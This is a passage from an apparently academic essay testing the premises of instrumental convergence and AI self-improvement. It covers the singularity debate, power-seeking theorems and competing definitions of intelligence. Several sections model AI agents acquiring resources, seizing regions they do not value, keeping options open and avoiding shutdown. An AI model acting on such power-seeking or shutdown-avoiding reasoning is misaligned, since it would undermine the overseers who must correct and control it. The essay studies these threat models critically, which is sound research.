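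A goal can also be bounded in amount. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paper clips. The agent can never be completely certain that it has made exactly 32 or that they all meet the specification, so it could use extra resources to check repeatedly. Each check would help less than the last, but Bostrom argues that an agent which maximises expected utility would keep checking, and keep acquiring resources to do so, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

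A small cost is enough to stop an agent from endlessly checking whether it has succeeded. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded, and that each check removes nine-tenths of its remaining doubt. The first check raises its confidence to 99.9%, the second to 99.99% and the third to 99.999%. If success is worth 1 and each check costs 0.0001, the third check is not worth making, because it adds only 0.00009 to the expected value. Bostrom's claim about unlimited resources likewise applies only where acquiring them has no relevant cost to the agent.

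Endless checking also gives the agent little reason to become more intelligent. Greater intelligence might help it design better checks, but once it is 99% sure of success, it can raise that probability by at most one percentage point. It should therefore refuse an upgrade that has a 2% chance of ruining the paper clips, whereas the system with 100 hours of open-ended work could accept almost a 17% chance of producing nothing. An agent that doesn't yet know how to make a paper clip has more to gain from greater intelligence, at least until it can make 32 reliably.

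### Buying help

An upgrade can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than using an outside adviser. Suppose an adviser could raise the system's output by half, as the 20-hour upgrade would, in return for a tenth of everything the system produces. The system would keep 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 units an hour and could start at once. Over 100 hours it would keep 135 units, compared with 120 for the upgrade.

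The system pays the adviser's fee for as long as it takes advice, but it pays for the upgrade only once. If the adviser could add nothing after the upgrade, upgrading would become the better choice at horizons beyond 200 hours. At horizons between 60 and 200 hours, the system would have a reason to become more intelligent only if it could not hire the adviser.

The advice has to be reliable, as Bostrom says. With 100 hours left, the system should prefer the upgrade if there is more than a one-in-three chance that it would have to pay for worthless advice. It may also need some intelligence of its own to tell good advice from bad.

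### Diminishing returns

The table assumes that each upgrade gives half the proportional gain of the last. Much of the dispute over how far self-improvement could go is about whether real improvements in AI become harder to find in this way.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against the view that self-improving systems would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, since rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, for example, researchers fitted a curve to world population growth and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026, but growth has since slowed.

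Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer hardware improved at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry made up the difference by using far more labour and capital. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty as human ones, because it comes from the problem and not from who is working on it.

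Bottlenecks and physical limits could also slow progress. If a tenth of an algorithm's running time goes to steps that can't be sped up, improving the other steps can't make the whole algorithm more than ten times as fast. New hardware requires mines, factories and energy, and transistors are already close to the size of atoms.

Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. This argument depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings use the Elo system, which is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds.

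For a robot that counts its wins, neither scale is quite right. If we ignore draws, a robot evenly matched with its opponents wins 50% of its games. A gain of 400 points raises this to about 91%, and another 400 to about 99%. The first gain multiplies its wins by 1.8 and the second by less than 1.1. If it keeps playing the same opponents, it will soon have little reason to improve, even if improving remains easy.

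Chalmers, who defends rapid growth, proposes that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He points out that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person, who is modestly less intelligent, designs nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

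Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* models the rate of improvement in intelligence as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further gain requires. To get an intelligence explosion, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He bases this on the claim that computing systems doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, and that doubling hardware capacity does not double intelligence.

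These objections concern a long chain of upgrades. A system deciding whether to make its next upgrade needs to know only whether that one is worthwhile. The system in the table that has 400 hours has reason to make four upgrades, despite steeply diminishing returns.

### Can feedback outweigh the difficulty?

Thorstad's critics reply that an improved system is better at making further improvements. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research.

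After its first upgrade, the system with 100 hours works 1.5 times as fast. If it also upgrades itself 1.5 times as fast, a second upgrade that would originally have taken 20 hours now takes about 13. The system then has nearly 67 hours left and produces 125 units in total, more than the 120 it would produce by stopping after one upgrade. But if the second upgrade is also 1.5 times as hard as the first, it takes 20 hours, and the system should stop after one.

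Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, generalise this contest by asking how much a 1% improvement in AI algorithms raises the rate at which researchers and AI systems find further improvements. Part of the effect is direct, since past discoveries can make later ones easier or harder. The rest comes through AI systems, which better algorithms make more capable of helping with the research. If the two parts add up to more than 1%, progress will accelerate without any growth in human labour or training compute. With a direct effect of 0.4%, for instance, progress would gradually slow if the effect through AI systems were 0.4%, but speed up if it were 0.7%.

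Using a published index of AI capabilities, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration of this kind requires each one-point rise in capability to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure since the launch of coding agents is 9%, though it appears to be increasing. They warn that both the data and the model are very uncertain. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of these researchers discuss several things that could cause an acceleration to fade, including shortages of data and computing power. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

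*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and uses the ratio to determine whether small improvements grow or fade over successive development cycles. Progress can be fast even while these improvements fade, if research is productive for other reasons. Improvements can also begin to compound before anyone sees progress speed up.

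Another dispute concerns how much research a large number of AI systems could do. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) defend the possibility of very fast growth, and also a weaker version of the hypothesis that they consider almost as worrying for AI safety. A commenter on their announcement objected that running two copies of an AI is not like hiring two researchers, because the copies have the same ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of an excellent researcher could work on different tasks, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by one person's duplicates to share all of that person's blind spots.

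Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that as developers apply more computing power and more AI agents to a problem, more of the work will be lost or repeated, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position between Thorstad and his critics. It describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but presents it as credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI models' capabilities enough to affect safety.

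## Whether most possible goals favour self-improvement

The third premise is that the benefits of greater intelligence outweigh its drawbacks for a wide range of goals, not just for winning at chess. This premise matters when a system's goal is unknown, as it is for systems that nobody has built yet. Anyone who knows the goal can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of an upgrade for that goal directly.

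Gallow's distinction between what is useful and what is rational to pursue applies to Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. Bostrom infers what is rational to pursue from what is useful, but only a claim about what is rational to pursue predicts behaviour. Gallow warns that saying a system "will be incentivised" to improve itself could mean either. He adds that the claim about usefulness can be trivially true. Gaining an ability can't make an agent worse off if the agent gives up nothing for it, but this is as true of dancing the Macarena as of intelligence.

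### Drawing desires at random

To test the claim about what is rational to pursue, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about what an agent wants. He represents its desires as a function that gives each possible world, meaning each complete way things could turn out, a number for how well it satisfies the agent. He then draws the function at random, under three conditions:

- No world has a higher expected number than any other.
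- Each world's number is as likely to fall a given distance above that expected value as below it.
- Learning the numbers for some worlds tells us nothing about the numbers for the rest.

Gallow then fixes a decision by specifying the available acts and how likely each is to lead to each world. If a rational agent has three acts to choose from and is more than one-third likely to choose a particular one, that act is a convergent means in his weak sense.

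Gallow needs probabilities because counting desires can't show whether most of them favour self-improvement. Whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. Gallow proves that an agent with random desires is exactly as likely to prefer the first act as to prefer the second.

With three or more options, the odds of choosing each can differ. Suppose a system can keep its present program, which leads to outcome A, switch to another well-tested program, which leads to B, or try an experimental upgrade, which leads to C or D with equal probability. Each outcome has an independent random value between 0 and 1. In any comparison of two options, the system is equally likely to prefer either. But if the upgrade has expected utility *m*, the chance that A and B are both worse is *m*², which averages 7/24.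 The system will therefore choose the upgrade about 29% of the time and each of the other options about 35% of the time. The upgrade's expected utility is an average of two random numbers, so it tends to be middling and is less likely than the others to be either the best or the worst.

Gallow proves that if an agent's desires are normally distributed, it is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. He thinks this counts slightly against cognitive enhancement, since an agent can't know what it will choose after being enhanced. The bias is modest. As long as the agent can care about which act it performs, it has at least a 25% chance of choosing each of three available acts.

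### Decisions in stages

Gallow finds two more biases when an agent makes a series of choices. Suppose the system can take outcome A now, or upgrade and then choose between B and C. It should upgrade if the better of B and C is better than A. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that it should upgrade is two in three. If upgrading let it choose among nine outcomes, the chance would be nine in ten.

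Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later in two kinds of agent. A "resolute" agent chooses a complete plan and sticks to it, and more of the possible plans begin with the act that leads to more choices. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will choose later and compares the single outcome it could take now with the best of the later ones. In many decisions, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping the same desires, because an agent with different desires would make the later choices differently.

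Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, acquiring resources or cognitive enhancement. An option that leaves more choices open can also carry a higher risk of death. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if the agent survives. A resolute agent with normally distributed desires is much more likely to play, because many more plans begin with playing than with the safe option.

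### Does the method leave out upgrades?

A reader who commented on the draft objected that none of Gallow's decisions includes the kind of act Bostrom had in mind. People expect an agent to improve itself because this would put it in a better position later. The reader proposed a model in which the state of the world is a list of 1,000 numbers and the agent has a million steps to edit them. Some acts make a small edit. Others, which represent better technology or greater intelligence, make later edits larger or more precise. The reader expected agents with the vast majority of random goals to start with the second kind of act.

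Gallow replied that he had proved results about every decision, not particular ones. He said the agent in the reader's model would be biased towards improving itself because more plans begin with self-improvement, but biased against it because those plans leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias would be stronger.

In a much smaller version, there are ten switches, all off, and the agent has four moves. Each move can flip one switch, or the agent can spend its first move on an upgrade that lets it flip up to three switches with each of the remaining three moves. Its goal specifies a position for every switch, and it earns 1 for each switch that ends up in the right position.

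There are 1,024 possible goals. For 638 of them, or 62%, the agent needs to flip at least five switches, so it does better with the upgrade. For the other 386, it needs to flip four or fewer, which it can do with or without the upgrade, so upgrading does not make it do worse.

These goals break Gallow's third condition, because arrangements that differ by only one switch have similar values. But the result is almost the same if each final arrangement has an independent random value. The agent can reach 386 arrangements without the upgrade and 1,023 with it. About 62% of the time, the best of the 1,023 is one of the 637 that require the upgrade. The agent is still equally likely to prefer either of any two plans that lead to different arrangements, but the upgrade has an advantage because it makes so many more arrangements possible.

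The reader was therefore right that random goals can favour self-improvement, but the advantage depends on how many moves the upgrade takes. If it took three of the four moves, the agent could flip only three switches with it and four without it. The upgrade would then be worse for 848 of the 1,024 goals, or 83%, and better for none. Even if goals are random, we still need to show that the upgrade makes up for the moves it takes.

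### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't value

Two groups of researchers have tried to prove versions of instrumental convergence. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) imagine a universe divided into regions. At each step, an agent acts in every region, and the resources it has allocated to a region determine which actions it can take there. The agent wants the highest total value across regions at the end. It is indifferent to a region if that region's state doesn't affect the total.

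The central theorem concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. Suppose the agent can extract resources there and eventually recover the resources it puts in, as when solar panels repay the energy used to make them. Suppose also that the extracted resources would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy involves extracting resources from that region. Another theorem extends this to an agent that does value the region, provided it could gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

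They illustrate the model with regions made of binary digits. The agent can destroy a digit by burning it, which releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in a region of four 0s, and next to it is a region of four 1s that it doesn't care about. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to burn two of its own digits to change the other two, so it ends up with two 1s. If it burns the second region instead, it can change all four 0s. Even if it valued the 1s in the second region, it would still burn them all as long as it valued each one less than half as much as a 1 in the first region.

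The theorems apply to any goal, random or not, for which the extra resources make a better result possible. Benson-Tilsen and Soares believe that this includes most agents' goals, but they don't prove it. Their agent also cares only about the final state of the universe, so delay in itself never makes an outcome worse. The model therefore doesn't fit an agent that wants to deliver milk as soon as possible.

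### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) explains in more detail what "most goals" means. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. Each action determines the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states, and a reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward.

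They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s*, the definition is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the highest expected total reward the agent can get from there. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and makes a reward one step later count for γ times as much. E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. The formula leaves out *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The factor at the front turns the total into an average per step.

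If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The theorem relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left to one final state or right to a choice of two, and aims only to maximise its long-run average reward. Swapping the labels of the left-hand state and one of the right-hand states turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right. So for every reward function that makes left the better choice, swapping those two states' rewards gives another that makes right the better choice. If the three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, right is better in four of the six possible orders.

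In the theorem, "most" means at least half of the reward functions produced by shuffling one function's numbers among the states in every possible way. When the symmetry holds, at least that many favour the option with more power, whichever function is shuffled. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises the figure to three-quarters for avoiding a dead end in one small example. These figures don't show which reward function a particular system has. An agent rewarded only in the left-hand state should go left, whichever option gives it more power.

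The original theorem also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant and acts optimally. Turner and Tadepalli point out that agents in the real world can't observe everything and that trained agents may be far from optimal, so they extend the analysis to other ways of making decisions. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the 2021 results support only a tendency to keep options open and avoid being shut down. Someone who likes having options may still have no interest in power over others.

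### Do the theorems cover intelligence?

Both theorems describe agents that already choose the best available strategy, which better reasoning can't improve, so neither is directly about becoming more intelligent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that "intelligence enhancement" is awkward to analyse in their model, because the agent is separate from the universe it acts on. They suggest a crude substitute, in which an agent can normally act only once every hundred turns but can act more often if it acquires certain resources. They think a model of agents with limited reasoning might reveal other convergent goals, such as gaining computing power and becoming more rational.

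Turner and colleagues' model could represent an upgrade as a route to a state with more options. The symmetry then requires everything the agent could do without the upgrade to have a counterpart after it, and the time the upgrade takes can break this correspondence. Suppose the agent can choose between two final states now or among three after an upgrade, and each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. If the upgrade takes no time, it is the better choice 60% of the time. If the wait accounts for half of the agent's discounted total, and the reward while waiting is another such random number, that falls to about 42%. For an agent that cares enough about the distant future, the wait hardly matters and the figure is again close to 60%.

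Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, connects intelligence to power more directly by counting cognitive enhancement as a way of gaining power. His agents choose between positions, each of which offers a range of lotteries, or sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. A position gives an agent more power if its range is wider. Using four definitions of "wider", he asks how likely an agent with random goals would be to choose the more powerful of two positions. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent values, that no set of values is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

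| The more powerful position | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Offers all the same lotteries and some others | More than half |
| Extends the range of lotteries in every direction | Certain |
| Offers all the same lotteries and some others, once we relabel the outcomes | At least half |
| Extends the range in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | More than half |

Tarsney treats some cognitive improvements as a way to get more information out of existing evidence. If that information is free, the improvement can't shrink the range of lotteries the agent can choose from, for much the same reason that Good's ideal agent never loses by accepting free information. An agent with random goals is therefore at least as likely to choose such an improvement as to refuse it, and more likely if the improvement makes any new lottery available.

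Of these results, this one supports the third premise most directly, but it covers only upgrades that take nothing away. Tarsney accepts that most real choices close off some possibilities, and an upgrade that takes an hour closes off whatever the agent could have done only in that hour. But he shows that an agent would accept some loss or risk for an increase in power of the second kind in the table, though how much depends on its goals.

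He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, which leaves the rest at one-sixth each. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the others should choose the first position, where it can be certain to avoid that outcome, because in the second it would still face a one-sixth chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second position, where its chance of success is a half instead of a third. To predict the choice, we would need to know which kind of agent is more common.

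Many upgrades probably involve trade-offs like this. One might make a system better at avoiding disasters, while another makes it better at achieving unlikely successes. Tarsney thinks convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. For most goals, few alternatives would be as attractive. The tendency is weaker where many agents compete and pursuing power is risky.

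### Better than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that doing one act rather than another promotes a goal if the first makes success more likely than the second does. Sharadin names the alternative each time because, if every act were compared with doing nothing, doing nothing could never promote a goal. Yet doing nothing is sometimes the best option, as it is for a job applicant who will be hired unless they send a follow-up message.

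Bostrom's claim about resources then becomes much less general. Acquiring an enormous amount of resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but agents rarely face that choice. Acquiring an enormous amount rather than a moderate amount doesn't help an agent buy a stick of gum, and it defeats the goal of being middle class. Bostrom's usual examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, where more resources always seem useful. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown most goals to be open-ended. Even when a goal is open-ended, pursuing a moderate amount may be better, because pursuing an enormous amount is harder and can fail in worse ways.

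Sharadin writes about resources, but the same reasoning applies to upgrades. The system with 100 hours left, from the earlier example, had a reason to upgrade rather than carry on as before, but no reason to upgrade rather than hire the adviser. This is an objection to inferring that "almost any agent would upgrade" from the claim that "almost any agent would do better with an upgrade than without". It doesn't apply to Omohundro's chess robot, because an expected-utility calculation already compares all the options.

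Sharadin considers a second account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. More computing power doesn't by itself add any digits of pi, so on this account acquiring it doesn't promote the goal of calculating them. But the same would be true of almost any preparation, including buying a saw to build a shelf. Sharadin notes that defenders of this account usually combine it with an account based on probability, which raises the question of alternatives again.

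### Which goals count?

"Most goals" has no definite meaning until someone assigns each goal a weight. Suppose every possible goal is to finish some job as soon as possible and, as in the earlier example, the upgrade is worthwhile only for jobs longer than 60 hours. If job lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 hours, 94% of goals favour the upgrade. If they run from 6 minutes to 1,000 hours and each tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 hours or 10 to 100 hours, is equally likely, only 31% do. Neither weighting is obviously more neutral.

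Gallow, Turner and Tarsney use symmetry conditions to express ignorance, so that no outcome is favoured in advance. But the systems that people build don't get their goals at random. Gallow mentions the objection that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than some arbitrary thing, but sets it aside for the sake of argument. Thorstad presses the objection, saying that we want to know how systems will behave given the choices their designers make. A theorem that leaves out those choices shows at most that designers need to use some judgement.

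Knowing what the designers chose could change the prediction in either direction. A company that trains systems to finish short, well-defined jobs would produce fewer goals that favour self-improvement than a random draw might, while one that trains them to increase profits indefinitely could produce more. Designers might also try to train systems to dislike self-modification. Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should think it no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out. That reasoning fails if training makes one of them more common.

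Tarsney considers random goals relevant because studying them could reveal a default tendency that developers would have to remove. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random or nearly random. If developers can't reliably control which goals a system ends up with, or can't check those goals before deployment, they have less reason to be confident that they have removed the tendency. He is unsure how hard that control will be. The harder it is, the more the results about random goals matter. But even a developer with no control wouldn't necessarily get goals that satisfy the symmetry conditions, because training could fail in a consistent direction.

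## Whether intelligence can be expressed as one number

The claim that almost any system would make itself more intelligent rests on a fourth premise, that there is a fact about which of two systems is more intelligent. This premise would be easy to defend if intelligence were a single quantity like weight. Psychologists, theorists and AI researchers have all proposed ways to measure it as one, but each proposal depends on a decision about which abilities to count and how much each should count.

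### IQ and the general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman called this tendency the *g*-factor, where *g* stands for "general intelligence" (Legg and Hutter, *Universal Intelligence*, 2007).

A general factor, or *g*, is a statistical quantity that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. If every pair of five tests has a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, a single weighted total of the scores can account for 60% of the variation between people. If the correlations were 0.25, it would account for 40%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the usual figure for human tests between 40 and 60%, so about half the variation has some other source. Many psychologists therefore describe intelligence as a hierarchy, with *g* at the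 top and more specialised abilities below it. Someone might have a high *g* and also an especially good musical sense.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) compares *g* to physical fitness. If we tested people on running, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, the results would correlate, and we could calculate a general factor of fitness. But a very fit person would not survive on the surface of Venus. Human intelligence has similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a computer following one of the simplest possible rules.

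An IQ is a measure of where someone stands in a population. It was originally the ratio of mental age to actual age, multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since given up the idea of mental age, which never made sense for adults, and now fit test results to a bell curve with an average of 100. With the usual standard deviation of 15, someone with an IQ of 115 did better than about 84% of the population, and someone with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98%. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so an IQ of 0 would not mean a complete lack of intelligence, and someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

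Legg and Hutter consider a scale like IQ, which scores each system relative to others, unsuitable for machines, because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the typical level keeps changing as technology advances. Such a scale would also give a system trying to maximise its IQ an incentive to make other AI systems worse.

The lack of a natural zero wouldn't affect such a system's choices, since adding 50 to every score would leave the same upgrade with the highest expected score. But the spacing between scores would affect them. Suppose a system with an IQ of 115 is considering an upgrade that is equally likely to raise it to 130 or lower it to 100. The expected IQ is 115 with or without the upgrade, so the system should be indifferent. But if its objective were the percentage of the population that it outperforms, the upgrade would lower its expected score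 from 84% to about 74%, and it should refuse. Since both scales rank everyone in the same order, a ranking is not enough to guide a system that is unsure how an upgrade will turn out.

### A universal measure

Legg and Hutter proposed a scale that doesn't depend on any population. They take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and define an agent's "universal intelligence" as

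Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It determines how likely each observation and reward is after each action.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment. The total can never be more than 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, the "reference machine".
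- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight the environment receives. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.
- **Σ** means adding up the results for every environment that a computer program can describe and that keeps to the limit on reward.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes relating intelligence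 to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for defining it this way.

AIXI, the theoretical agent that Ring and Orseau gave a delusion box, has the highest possible universal intelligence. An agent can be superb at one complicated task and still score very low. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. A very basic program that remembers which action has brought the best rewards after each observation would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

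The chess robot has the same problem as Deep Blue. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, going from losing every game to winning every game would add at most 2^(−1000) to the robot's score for that environment. Mastering an environment with a 10-bit description could add almost 0.001, but it wouldn't win the robot any games. Universal intelligence also doesn't measure how much computation an agent uses. An upgrade that let the robot choose the same moves in half the time would let it play more games without changing its universal intelligence.

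Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly. Confirming that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does, and there is no general method for telling which of those programs will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a calculation can only approach the true value in the limit, so turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. One approach is to generate environments at random, test the agent in each, and combine the results.

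Legg and Hutter don't think this counts against the definition. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. If they had defined randomness as passing a certain set of tests, someone could have built a regular sequence that passed them all.

### How the choice of computer changes the ranking

Even if we could calculate every K(μ), an environment's complexity would still depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. This is negligible for many purposes, but each bit changes an environment's weight by a factor of two, so a 10-bit translation program can change it by a factor of about 1,000.

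The choice of reference machine can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A earns 0.8 in a maze and 0.2 in a card game, while agent B earns 0.2 in the maze and 0.8 in the card game. If the maze takes 3 bits to describe on the reference machine and the card game takes 5, the two environments add about 0.106 to A's score and 0.05 to B's. On a machine where the maze takes 5 bits and the card game takes 3, they add 0.05 to A's score and about 0.106 to B's.

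Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine could affect which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that without a restriction like this, the effect can be almost as large as the scale allows.

Their proof starts with any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing. They describe an environment that works normally while the agent does nothing, but permanently stops giving reward if the agent does anything else. They choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short description, so that it receives nearly all the weight. On that machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

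AIXI's score also depends on the choice of reference machine. AIXI itself uses one to decide which environments are likely, and some choices make it behave so badly that it scores close to the minimum when measured on an ordinary machine. Conversely, for any version of AIXI, there is a reference machine for the measurement on which it scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1.

Leike and Hutter accept that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do so by working out how easily different machines can simulate one another, but the calculation turned out to have no solution. Requiring a machine to be easy to translate to and from some standard machine would still leave us to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is subjective.

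If a system's objective were to maximise its universal intelligence score, whoever chose the reference machine would in effect choose the system's goal. With a reference machine that makes doing nothing score highly, an idle system would already be near the maximum and would have almost no reason to improve itself.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Chollet rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence and argues that most tests of AI measure the wrong thing. Developers can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data, without making the system any better at handling something new. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players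 below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new situations are from those it practised on. In his formal version, the system practises a task and then produces a "skill program", a frozen copy of what it has learned. The skill program is then tested on new situations without further help. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise the same amount, the more intelligent one produces the better skill program.

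For example, two chess learners might start with the same knowledge and each play 1,000 practice games. If the first then beats a certain opponent 60% of the time and the second beats the same opponent 40%, the first is more intelligent as far as chess is concerned. If the second then practised for another million games and won 80% of the time, it would be the better player but no more intelligent than before.

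On this definition, several kinds of self-improvement don't increase intelligence. A chess robot that adds a table of solved endgames, or trains for longer, gains only skill. Since skill wins games, the robot may have no use for more intelligence in Chollet's sense unless it expects to face something unfamiliar. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a strong player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

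Somebody still has to choose the range of tasks for this definition. Chollet cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that all optimisation methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally, so one method can be better overall only if some problems count more than others. He considers it entirely subjective to value one range of tasks over another, and recommends using the tasks that matter to people.

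In the same paper he introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to require only the basic knowledge people are born with, such as a sense of objects and small numbers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests built around such a specific kind of puzzle may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

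### One scale for many benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a single score for AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Averaging the results wouldn't work, because most models have taken only some of the tests, and the tests differ greatly in difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method that Epoch uses instead. It assumes that

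score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is the slope, or how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Only the scores are known, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

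They estimated a capability of 1.60 for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and 2.65 for GPT-5, from 2025. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the predicted scores are about 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

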